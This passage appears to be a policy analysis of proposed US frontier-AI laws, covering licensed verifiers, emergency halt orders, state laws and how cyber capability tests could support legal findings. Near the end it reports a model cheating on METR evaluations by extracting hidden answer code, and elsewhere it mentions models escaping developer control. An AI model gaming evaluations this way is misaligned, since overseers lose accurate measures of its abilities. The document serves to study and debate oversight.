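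Suppose Northlake is a very large developer because it trained its Osprey model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this bill would not cover the smaller model, Heron. Commerce Department officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them.

Northlake would not need an IVO until a year after the department first licensed one that was able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the department issued that licence in January 2028, the duty would begin in January 2029, but it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

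After that, the IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The department could also order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. But the bill does not require an assessment before each release. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading developers at about two months, so Northlake might release three models between one report and the next.

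### What an assessment covers

The FRONTIER Act defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's risk framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation of detected risks are adequate. The review covers Northlake's internal use of its models as well as their release. It covers only "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model would also have to contribute in one of the ways the Act lists, such as by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

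A favourable assessment therefore does not certify what a model can do. If the IVO agrees, from Northlake's test results, that Osprey can take over a defended network, it then examines who may use that function, how quickly Northlake's monitoring detects an intrusion, and whether the safety staff can overrule the sales department. If these controls are sound, Northlake gets a favourable report even though Osprey has a dangerous capability. A competitor with a weaker model and careless controls might get an unfavourable one. A hospital that wanted to know whether Osprey could break into its network would have to look in the supporting detail, which Northlake might have redacted.

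The bill's wording is confusing on this point. In places it refers to "models verified by the IVO", and buyers might easily mistake a favourable report on Northlake for approval of Osprey.

The standard also departs from the theory of regulatory markets, in which government sets a measurable outcome. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no maximum probability of a disaster and no method for valuing the benefits. The Commerce Department must write minimum requirements for assessments, which might help. Otherwise, the IVO would have to estimate how much Osprey was worth to hospitals, software companies and everyone else, and expertise in breaking into computer networks doesn't qualify people to do that. Two honest IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions because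 they valued the benefits differently. The section "Who may hold the power, and how independent they can be" covers whether the constitution allows private bodies to hold such power.

### How officials would license and remove an IVO

An organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must describe the applicant's tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and how it will keep its methods current. It must also list the qualifications of the people who will do the work. An IVO may subcontract part of an assessment to specialists but remains responsible for the result.

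This is the part of the FRONTIER Act closest to Clark and Hadfield's proposal, because applicants design the methods and officials judge them. Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. No plan can literally meet the second requirement, because inspecting a company cannot ensure that it acts on the findings. In practice, she would probably ask whether the plan was good enough to find serious problems.

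The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if she finds that the IVO has lost its independence, that its methods are obsolete or that it has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. She must also revoke it if models the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to make it. This exception gives IVOs a reason to report problems in writing. It may also encourage very long reports, because an IVO that listed every possible correction could later claim to have warned of whatever went wrong.

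### What follows from an unfavourable report

Suppose that on 1 March Northlake's IVO reports to both the company and the Commerce Department that Northlake's monitoring would miss most misuse of Osprey. Northlake has until 15 March to describe the corrections it has made or plans to make, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether they are adequate. By 31 March, Northlake must send the department a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

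If the opinion is unfavourable, the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require Northlake to adopt the IVO's recommendations or stop selling Osprey. Northlake risks fines of up to $1 million a day if it fails to retain an IVO, refuses it access, misses a required report or misrepresents the facts. Federal and participating state attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction, but only to make the company comply with the verification section. The text does not clearly allow them to ask a court to block a model that a verifier considers too dangerous, although the Washington Examiner reported that they could.

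Future regulations might make the recommendations binding. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase could mean that Northlake must correct its monitoring. But it appears in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, so it could equally mean that an IVO must correct its own work.

Under the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order restricting the model ("The case for a narrow power to halt, or for no mandate" covers these orders). In all other cases, an unfavourable conclusion works mainly by informing people. Customers and insurers can read the redacted report, and a company that ignored it might have trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

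### From the June draft to the next version

Obernolte and Trahan published their first version as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It had the same basic standard of acceptable mitigation but would have covered more companies and given each IVO more to do.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | The director of CAISI | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
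| Who must retain one | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| What the IVO does | Checks compliance and assesses adequacy | Assesses adequacy, while a separate auditor checks compliance |
| When the duty begins | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence for an IVO with capacity, or later for companies that qualify later |
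| If verified models lack acceptable mitigation | The IVO loses its licence | The IVO keeps its licence if it gave warning and the developer failed to act |
| If the IVO sees an imminent catastrophic risk | It tells attorneys general within seven days | It tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| When the provisions expire | After three years | No expiry date |

The new starting date fixes a defect in the June draft, which could have required companies to hire licensed IVOs before any existed. The higher thresholds are harder to justify on safety grounds. A company with $2 billion in revenue can train a model as dangerous as Osprey. Under the July bill, an auditor would check only that the company followed its own framework, and nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

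Much of the opposition to the draft concerned state laws. The draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO criticised its limits on the states. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic group, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The July bill's restriction on states covers a narrower subject but has no time limit. It would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, risk disclosures or incident reports.

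Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the duty to report safety incidents and subject developers to new audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors largely without people. The summary mentions no change to how IVOs are chosen or to the legal effect of their conclusions.

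### What the states have done

Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. Its SB 315 became law in July 2026, and from 2028 large frontier developers must undergo an annual independent audit concerning catastrophic risks. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but the law names no body to designate them. A developer can therefore hire any auditor it believes meets these requirements, and may learn only afterwards, perhaps in court, that the state disagrees.

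California has done the reverse. SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate organisations as IVOs if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to act as IVOs must be designated by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration is a weaker check than designation because it mainly identifies auditors to the public.

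If the law doesn't require developers to buy an assessment, they need another reason to pay for one. Connecticut offers one through a pilot programme enacted in May 2026. The state can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state standards, and a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This gives the verifier's conclusion some legal weight without making it a condition of release. It also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to a company that expects to be sued.

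Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, is still a proposal. It would let IVOs seek a voluntary licence from the state attorney general, who could revoke it if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Each IVO would choose which risks to assess, so the government would not set the outcome, which is an essential part of a regulatory market.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably stop Illinois from enforcing its audits, because they impose an obligation on developers in an area the bill bars states from regulating. California's voluntary designations might survive, because they require nothing of developers. Under Trahan's version, a court might have to decide whether the Illinois law was stricter than the federal one, which would be difficult because the Illinois audits are less frequent than the federal assessments but may cover companies too small to need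 an IVO.

### Access and the scope of a finding

Kalkar and colleagues want narrower findings than the FRONTIER Act would produce. In their design, an IVO would assess a particular version of a system for a stated use, and its conclusion would not extend to the developer or its other products. A model might need an assessment when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft e-mails. They also object that current bills focus on catastrophic risks and, in their view, neglect more common harms. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, and their proposals would create a much larger market for such work, but their argument for narrow assessments is still sound. An assessment of Northlake's general framework could easily miss a fault that appears only when a bank connects Osprey to its payment system.

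The FRONTIER Act is fairly strong on access. An IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff, use of the developer's systems and any other information it reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limits in its report. If Northlake refused to hand over its logs, an attorney general could sue, but the lawsuit might take longer than the six months between reports.

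Kalkar and colleagues would settle such disputes through an arbitration authority with binding powers. Before testing began, the IVO would record its question, methods and the evidence it needed, and an oversight body would check that its requests were proportionate. An IVO that did not get enough information could report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so a developer could not pass by withholding documents. Northlake's customers would then learn that nobody had been able to verify its monitoring, which is more useful than a favourable report with a caveat on page 40.

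### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The main objection to private evaluators is that they will compete on leniency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer "shall retain" its IVO, so Northlake would choose its own assessor and presumably pay it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors bought these securities, which collapsed with the housing market.

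The pressure on an IVO might be worse because it would have so few possible clients. If five companies had to buy assessments, an IVO that lost one of them would lose a fifth of the entire market. ("Whether certifiers keep up and stay independent in practice" covers experiments on who pays the auditor.)

Clark and Hadfield answer that government watches results, so a lenient regulator soon loses its licence. This could work for drones, which fly often enough to produce useful accident figures, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a lenient IVO leaves each client with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, while a strict one reduces the chance to 0.1 percent. If each had five clients for five years, the lenient IVO would have about a 78 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe and the strict one about 98 percent, so officials who looked only at outcomes usually could not tell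 them apart.

They would have to judge the quality of the work instead, and the FRONTIER Act gives them some ways to do this. The Under Secretary can inspect the unredacted report and its supporting materials, and can order a new assessment to reproduce the findings. The head of the IVO's team must sign a statement that the report is accurate and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress each year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

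A repeat assessment is probably the most useful of these checks, but someone competent has to do it. A rival IVO might hope to win Northlake as a client the following year. If officials did it, the government would need much of the expertise that private evaluators were supposed to supply.

The bill has other gaps. It forbids developers to make an annual compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, but for IVOs it leaves the matter to regulations. It also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Only people who suffer death or serious physical injury, or their representatives, may sue, and they must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in an attack by Osprey could recover nothing from an IVO that had ignored obvious warnings. This protection is presumably there because few firms would assess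 frontier models if a single disaster could bankrupt them. But it removes a pressure that might make IVOs more careful, so the bill relies more on the threat of losing the licence.

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, much as drug companies pay fees that support FDA reviews. A separate administrator would select an IVO for each assessment, mainly on the quality of its plan and past work, and pay it as it completed agreed stages. The IVO's pay would not depend on how many faults it found. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. IVOs could not sell advice to the developers they assess, and individual evaluators would have to stand aside if they or close relatives owned shares in the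 developer. Part of the fund would pay for repeat assessments, which neither the developers nor the original IVO could block.

This seems a better answer to the leniency objection than the threat of losing a licence, because Northlake could no longer reward an IVO for a favourable report. IVOs would still compete, but for the administrator's approval. Some bias could remain, since evaluators might still hope for a job at Northlake. The administrator would also need staff who could tell a rigorous testing plan from one that only looked rigorous, and those staff would have to come from the same small pool of experts.

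## The case for a narrow power to halt, or for no mandate

Approval rules and compulsory verification both burden developers whose models may be harmless. Some legislators and companies would prefer that developers release models freely and that government stop a model only after finding that it poses a grave and imminent danger. The Trump administration goes further and opposes any new mandate, relying on voluntary commitments and existing law.

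### Why wait for a finding of danger

The best argument for a narrow power to halt is that it is easier to show by testing that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one, and officials using this power would only have to show that the model has one. They also wouldn't have to review every harmless model, so five launches in one week would not create a queue. The power can also cover a company's internal use of a model.

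Its main weakness is that somebody has to notice the danger and warn officials before the harm occurs or the developer publishes the weights. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it. A LessWrong analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no actual harm, but objects that government could still act only on large events. That is slightly too harsh, since officials could also act before a disaster happened. But they could halt a model over a theft of weights only if the theft created a material risk of a disaster.

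### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Section 8 of the bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" risk of the kind that licensed verifiers would assess, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could act on a verifier's referral or on any other information. The power covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including developers too small to need a verifier.

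The bill sets a minimum size for the possible disaster but no minimum probability. If evaluators estimate a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people next month, the expected toll is 20 deaths, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the risk is "material" or "impending". The power is therefore less narrow than the figure of 50 suggests.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. Normally the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close to wait. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, although the hearing officer may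 be someone the Secretary has chosen.

A final order requires a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. Each order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It can restrict only one function or one group of users. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

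The technical side of this procedure is weaker than the legal side. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule her. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making the full finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who published no methods would not have to prepare one. Congress could close this gap by requiring the department to publish its methods within a year.

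### Anthropic's draft, the Senate talks and kill switches

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public on 16 October 2026, uses the same thresholds but covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk of this kind to the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend it.

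A group of senators has discussed a broader power. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, worked with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would give AI developers a legal "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and their developers could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the negotiators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable care and send government auditors to test products. These details come mostly from unnamed aides and lobbyists.

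The senators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November Cruz still hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

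The AI Kill Switch Act, as its name suggests, concerns whether developers can stop their models, which the other proposals largely take for granted. An order to suspend a model achieves little if its developer can no longer stop it, for example because copies are running on computers nobody has located. Some lawmakers want certain companies to preserve a "kill switch" so they could still stop their systems after a breach, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes mandatory kill switches among the ideas gaining support in both parties. A duty to keep a switch does not settle who may order a company to use it, so it would work best alongside an order like the FRONTIER Act's.

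| Design | Who finds the danger | What they must find | Who orders the halt | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, at first only provisionally | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary at the hearing, then the developer in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators report it and a judge decides | An imminent risk above the threshold, from one of three causes | A federal judge in Washington | The Commerce Department |
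| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Unsettled, possibly government auditors | That a model is unsafe, by a standard still under negotiation | The government, with details unsettled | The developer may have to prove reasonable care, and must sue to undo a block |
| Kill switch, as AP describes it | AP names no official | A breach | AP names no official | The developer, which must keep its system stoppable |

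### One incident under two bills

Suppose Northlake has put Osprey, its larger model, on sale. On 1 March its outside evaluator discovers that customers can get Osprey to break, without human help, into the computers that run water-treatment plants. Someone has already broken into the computers at three plants this way but has not changed any settings. The evaluator thinks an attack could seriously injure hundreds of people within days.

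Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must tell the Commerce Secretary by 4 March. The Secretary decides there is no time for notice and issues a provisional order the same day. The order bars Osprey from connecting to industrial control systems but lets Northlake keep selling it for other uses. Northlake requests a hearing on 6 March, so the Secretary must decide by 5 April. If the Secretary upholds the order that day, it lapses on 12 April unless a final order replaces it.

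Northlake can't challenge the order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary makes it final. If the evaluator was wrong, the company could lose more than five weeks of sales to power companies and factories before any judge looked at the evidence.

Under Anthropic's draft, when the Commerce Department learns of the danger depends partly on when the evaluator finishes its assessment. If the evaluator sees the danger on 1 March but finishes on 12 March, it has until 15 March to report it. The department might learn of the break-ins sooner, because the draft also requires developers to report major safety incidents. In either case, Osprey keeps working until the department has prepared a petition and persuaded a judge.

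A judge might issue a temporary order within a day or two, if the final text leaves the ordinary federal rules for emergencies in place. The bigger difference is that Commerce would have to overcome Northlake's objections before the restriction began. Northlake's lawyers could argue, for example, that plant staff would notice any change and switch to manual control, so few people would be hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could impose the restriction first and answer that argument at the hearing.

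The two bills also cover different causes of danger. If Osprey instead secretly helped someone make nerve gas, the Secretary could still act under the FRONTIER Act, which covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. As reported, Anthropic's draft covers only biological weapons, so Commerce would have no case unless the plan also involved a cyberattack or an escape. Neither bill would stop Osprey from helping thieves take $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, because no single incident would reach $1 billion.

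### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Critics said Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, objected that the Commerce Department would have to go to court and that evaluators could certify themselves. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

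The Osprey example supports the comparison with the FRONTIER Act. The draft may also make a model harder to stop than it is today. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models by letter, without asking a judge. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News, reports that the restriction lasted from 12 to 30 June and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. But export law is poorly suited to restricting Americans' access, and the draft would give government a clear power to stop a model for everyone.

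Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone, but considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, Reuters reported. His main worry was that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft forbids developers to tie an evaluator's pay to the result, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. This matters for a narrow power to halt because a lenient evaluator might never send the warning that starts the process.

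Anthropic replied that the draft followed the policy framework it had published in June and would let government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Stanciuc reported that Anthropic also told lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough". That change would not remove the need for a judge or introduce licences for evaluators.

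*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June House draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but said it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws. If Anthropic's final text overrode fewer, that could affect Bullock's overall judgment, since the public would give up less protection elsewhere in return for a weak power to halt.

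The thresholds have drawn criticism too. Baker Botts noted in November that, judging by the leading developers' incident reports, no incident so far had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government might still have been able to use the power, because the draft concerns the risk of such harm. But officials would often have to prove that an incident with minor consequences had nearly been a disaster, and a company's lawyers would point to how little harm it had done.

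Anthropic has an interest in a high standard of proof, since it would be one of the regulated companies and had its own models suspended in June. Its preference for a judge is still defensible, because a judge does not answer to the president. A short provisional order followed by a prompt court hearing might keep most of the protection a judge offers without leaving a dangerous model running in the meantime. The section "How courts would review a finding or a refusal" covers how much process a company is owed in an emergency.

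### The case against any mandate

President Trump said in September that existing law gave government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, and Reuters took this to mean that he would not sign new rules for AI. He dismissed calls to slow the technology as "negative forces". In March the White House did ask Congress for laws on subjects such as child protection, electricity costs and intellectual property, but AP's summary of the request includes nothing about testing or approving frontier models.

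The administration's alternative is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has called the approach "self-policing".

At its best, this approach gets outside auditors into the companies within months, while Congress may argue for years. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies hired auditors by their end-of-December deadline. But a company that dislikes its auditor's questions can refuse to answer them without breaking any law. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition warned in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Nat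 Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, because people find it harder to understand why the models act as they do.

Opponents of a mandate win if nothing passes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. A bill that Trump would sign is therefore more likely to resemble the narrow power to halt than a full approval system.

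**Delay.** Leading developers release models about every two months, so a 60-day review of each one could keep doctors, researchers and other users a generation behind. The best reply is that most rules need not delay every release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the June House draft required developers to publish their safety testing instead of seeking approval. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would delay only models that officials considered dangerous. Having no mandate doesn't guarantee speed either. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales in June to a restriction imposed without any licensing law, and had no timetable for when it would end.

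**Advantage to incumbents.** A review that costs $5 million takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that licences would concentrate the market in a few companies, and that widespread dependence on the same few models would create new risks. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American interstate airline market, did not admit a single new major airline from 1938 until deregulation in 1978.

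But the Board could consider whether the public needed another airline, whereas the FAA considers only whether an aircraft is safe. An AI statute could likewise forbid the agency to consider competition, and public fees could pay for small developers' reviews. However, exempting small developers altogether would also exempt any dangerous models they trained. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about concentration therefore counts against costly reviews of every model, but much less against a power that officials would rarely use.

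**Standards could be frozen too early.** Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and a law that names today's methods could force companies to run useless tests for years. Compute thresholds already go out of date this way. Congress can avoid much of this problem by stating in the statute what tests must show and leaving the methods to regulations that expire unless officials renew them. The drug law's requirement of "adequate and well-controlled investigations" has lasted more than sixty years, though drug trials changed more slowly than AI tests do. Voluntary standards can also become outdated, because companies have little reason to replace a test they already pass.

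**Competition with China.** Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, according to AP. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that in May 2025 his officials already regarded private AI development as vital to national security, partly because China's industry was catching up. On this view, every week of review gives Chinese companies another week to close the gap. The argument is strongest against rules that interrupt training or keep a model from the armed forces. A 30-day review before public release need not do either, because the developer can keep training its next model and the Pentagon can use the current one.

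Chinese companies must also complete a filing process before they launch most chatbots. Thune, who leads the president's party in the Senate, told reporters that Congress could guard against the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". He may be too optimistic, since a review that delays sales also delays the revenue that pays for the next training run. But the loss would be small if reviews were short, and the country could also become less competitive if criminals used an American model to cripple hospitals.

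A president who controls approvals can use them to reward allies and punish critics. According to Reuters, the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June, the Commerce Department forced the company to suspend its models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the first dispute influenced the second, and that uncertainty is a reason to worry about giving officials more power.

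But those events took place without a mandate. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to describe the danger in writing and notify Congress within three days. They had to do neither to send the June letter. They could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as access by foreigners.

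The Secretary could also abuse the procedure. A provisional order issued just before a launch could last up to 45 days and then lapse. Because the bill generally allows court review only after a final order, a judge might never examine the evidence. Letting the developer sue over a lapsed order would help. But to abuse the power to halt, an official would have to invent a danger and defend the claim at a hearing, while an official who controlled approvals could punish a company by not answering its application. The risk of political misuse is therefore a better argument against requiring approval before release than against a narrow power to halt.

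## Whether capability tests can support a legal finding

Whether today's tests can support a legal finding depends heavily on how the statute words that finding. Officials who want to halt a model must show that it has a dangerous capability, while those who approve models usually need evidence that a model lacks one or that its safeguards work.

### From a score to a finding

UK AISI has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a model attempts a 32-step attack, grouped into nine milestones, to take data from a protected internal database. The model must explore the network, steal credentials and move from one machine to another. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original evaluation ran each model as an agent that alternates between reasoning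 and acting, and gave it Kali Linux, a standard collection of security tools.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish UK AISI's multi-step cyber test, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

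UK AISI then drew a conclusion about real networks from a simulated one, as the official did in the Heron example. It concluded that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help, once someone has given it access to the network. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The simulated network has no active defenders, lacks common defensive tools and does not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

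An official could sign that conclusion, because it is specific and the evidence supports it. But it would not satisfy the illustrative clause in "How statutes turn a technical finding into a legal consequence", which defined intrusion capability as the ability to take over a network running current security software in at least one in ten attempts. Even finishing all ten attempts would not have shown that Mythos Preview met this definition. UK AISI is developing tests with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Before legislators write "defended" into a statute, they should check that the agency can test models against defended networks.

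### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model would succeed in the long run. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6.

These intervals overlap so much that the two scores alone are weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is better. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would beat the older by at least this margin up to about 13 percent of the time. But the improvement is probably real, because the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", that the older one failed.

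If a statute covers any model that "can" take over a network, one genuine success is enough. If it specifies a success rate, the number of attempts matters more. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would finish three or more of ten attempts about 7 percent of the time, so the April result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for showing a rate above one in ten. The later result meets that standard easily, because such a model would finish six or more only about once in 7,000 sets of ten. An agency should fix the number of attempts in advance, because evaluators who can keep going until the result looks convincing will reach a false conclusion more often than these figures suggest.

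Proving that a model lacks a capability takes far more attempts. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of about 31 percent, the upper end of the 95 percent interval. The table shows how many consecutive failures an evaluator would need to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below a given level. It uses a one-sided calculation because only the upper limit matters.

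| To show that the success rate is below | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

No number of failed attempts to take over a network would show that a model's success rate is zero. Testing therefore can't prove that a model "cannot" do it, even if a statute requires that proof. If the statute instead sets a maximum success rate, an evaluator can test for it with a finite number of attempts. The legislature should set that rate low enough to allow for attackers who try many times.

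Running 300 attempts need not be prohibitively expensive. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so 300 attempts would use up to 30 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, they would cost up to $150,000.

The harder problem is that these calculations assume independent attempts under representative conditions. If the evaluators give a model poor instructions for 300 attempts, it may make the same mistake in all of them. A failure can also be easy to misread. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network and never reached the industrial part. UK AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version finished the whole attack in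 3 of 10 attempts.

A certificate that said only "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have become misleading even though no model was released under a new name. Certificates should identify the exact version tested, and a developer that replaces that version should have to tell the certifier.

### Choices that change the result

UK AISI also tests models on shorter cyber tasks, limiting them to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. It accepts that the limit understates what models can do. Six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or longer. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them within the limit, and on every attempt at the sixth once UK AISI removed the limit. The restricted test is useful for tracking progress but unsuitable for certifying that a model lacks a capability, because a well-funded attacker can buy more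 tokens.

How testers treat cheating can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

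METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

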